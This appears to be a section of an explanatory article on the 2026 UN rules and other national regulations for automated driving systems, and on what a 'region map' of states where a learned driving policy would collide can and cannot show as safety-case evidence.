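On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

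Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The expected wait was about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text sets no numerical performance limits. One of the draft's requirements is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause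 a collision".

A region map can serve as evidence in a safety case. The claim might be that the car will not hit a leader braking at up to 6 m/s² from any state the car meets in its permitted traffic. The argument would be that the region computed backwards from contact contains none of those states, and that tests outside the region produced no collisions. The evidence would be the map, the test results, the track runs that checked the brakes, and the log of the states the car meets.

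The rules also require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Authorities can examine the tools and ask for more tests, so an assessor who submits a map should expect questions about time steps, safety checks and driver models.

The accompanying guidance gives some idea of how authorities will judge such evidence. A Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists four ways to describe how much a set of tests covers, and says none is enough alone: the operating environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A region map mainly describes one type of scenario in great detail, so it can't replace the other three. Another proposal would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, including at or beyond the limits of the conditions the system is designed for.

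After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety-related events. A proposal from SAE, the engineering standards body, would have them use the frequency and severity of a performance problem to judge whether it is an unreasonable risk. For accidental weaknesses, this is the calculation at the start of this section. But a weakness at speeds and gaps that ordinary traffic almost never reaches would pass a frequency test, and a hostile driver could still exploit it.

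### Rules on hostile drivers

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to run an audited system for finding, reducing and monitoring cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and to report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation concerns threats to a vehicle's electronic components and their functions, so tampering with a policy's training data or weights fits within its scope. It probably doesn't cover an attack in which the vehicle ahead only slows down at the right moment, because that doesn't interfere with any electronics.

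ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a policy misjudging an unusual situation. It aims to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Searching for a vulnerable region and then checking outside it fits both aims. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. ISO 34502 sets out how to build the test scenarios and, like Regulation 157, concentrates on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A manufacturer could therefore follow all three documents without considering the worst possible behavior of a lead vehicle.

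The EU's 2022 regulation partly addresses this shortcoming. Like Regulation 157, it requires a vehicle to avoid hitting a leader that brakes fully, whatever the leader's motive, unless another vehicle has cut in. A car at 4.0 m/s, 2.4 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s, can avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s².

That answer can change with the passengers a vehicle carries. For cut-ins, the assumed braking limit in the same regulation is 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle carries standing or unbelted people. A shuttle that never braked harder than that would need a gap of 3.0 m to avoid the collision in this state, so a gap of 2.4 m would be too short. The same policy therefore needs separate maps for a car and a shuttle.

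### Updates and national rules

The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record which software version was running at each logged event, along with the time, place and reason. This lets investigators match a crash to the right map. The list of data for each event doesn't include the gap or the leader's speed, so an operator who wants to measure exposure has to keep fuller logs. (The Commission has amended the regulation since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.)

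Regulators have not settled how to treat updates to learned policies. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted changes to Regulation 155 and to Regulation 156, which covers software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would regulate how companies develop and change their models, partly to avoid having to approve each model again after an update. However, a sound development process does not show where a policy with a particular set of weights brakes, so the manufacturer would still need to recompute the map after each update. Japan raised a related concern that when one neural network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, the system's behaviour can be hard to reproduce and its crashes hard to explain.

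The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards. In January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for comments on the UN draft, partly to inform any future American rules, according to NHTSA (2026). On 31 July it began updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, testing and continuous monitoring, and the comment period is due to close a year later. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and is intended to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

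Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. China has gone further towards binding rules. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

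### What to demand with a region map

None of these rules prescribes a format for a region map, so whoever commissions one should ask for at least the following.

| Item | What the assessor should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | The exact weights, inputs, decision interval and any safety filter | A retrained policy needs a new map |
| Target set | The formula, and how it measures the gap | Leaving out a ½ moved one published boundary by 0.25 m |
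| Neighbour limits | Hardest braking and acceleration, number of cars, whether they can cut in | A leader limited to gentle braking makes the region look small |
| Time horizon | How many seconds before the collision the map covers | A one-second map omits the start of a ten-second approach |
| Miss rate | The upper limit on missed states, where the test states came from, and how the neighbours behaved | A high success rate inside the region says nothing about states outside it |
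| Exposure | Entries per kilometre by road type, with an error range, and the collision chance and impact speed | The region's size alone doesn't give a crash rate |
| Remedy | What changed, and a new map of the complete system | A repair can move the danger to other speeds |

The most worrying omission is the limits set on neighbouring vehicles, because the other entries are hard to interpret without them. A region with no recorded collisions could mean that the policy is sound or that the simulated lead vehicle could hardly brake.

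The assessor should also hand over the simulator settings and the stored states near the edge, with their outcomes, so that a regulator can rerun them.

### What a map cannot prove

A map covers only the variables in it and applies only to the model behind it. A map of two speeds and one gap can't rule out the multi-car triggers of Chen and colleagues or the rhythmic ones of Burbano and colleagues. It also can't show that nobody tampered with the policy.

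A small region also doesn't prove that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because the map covers only car-following. A policy that never hits the car ahead can still run a red light or fail to see a pedestrian. To compare the fleet with human drivers, the operator needs crash data from similar roads, covering enough distance to count serious crashes. Even with a good crash record, the operator still has reason to repair a known region, because the map identifies speeds and gaps at which the policy remains vulnerable.
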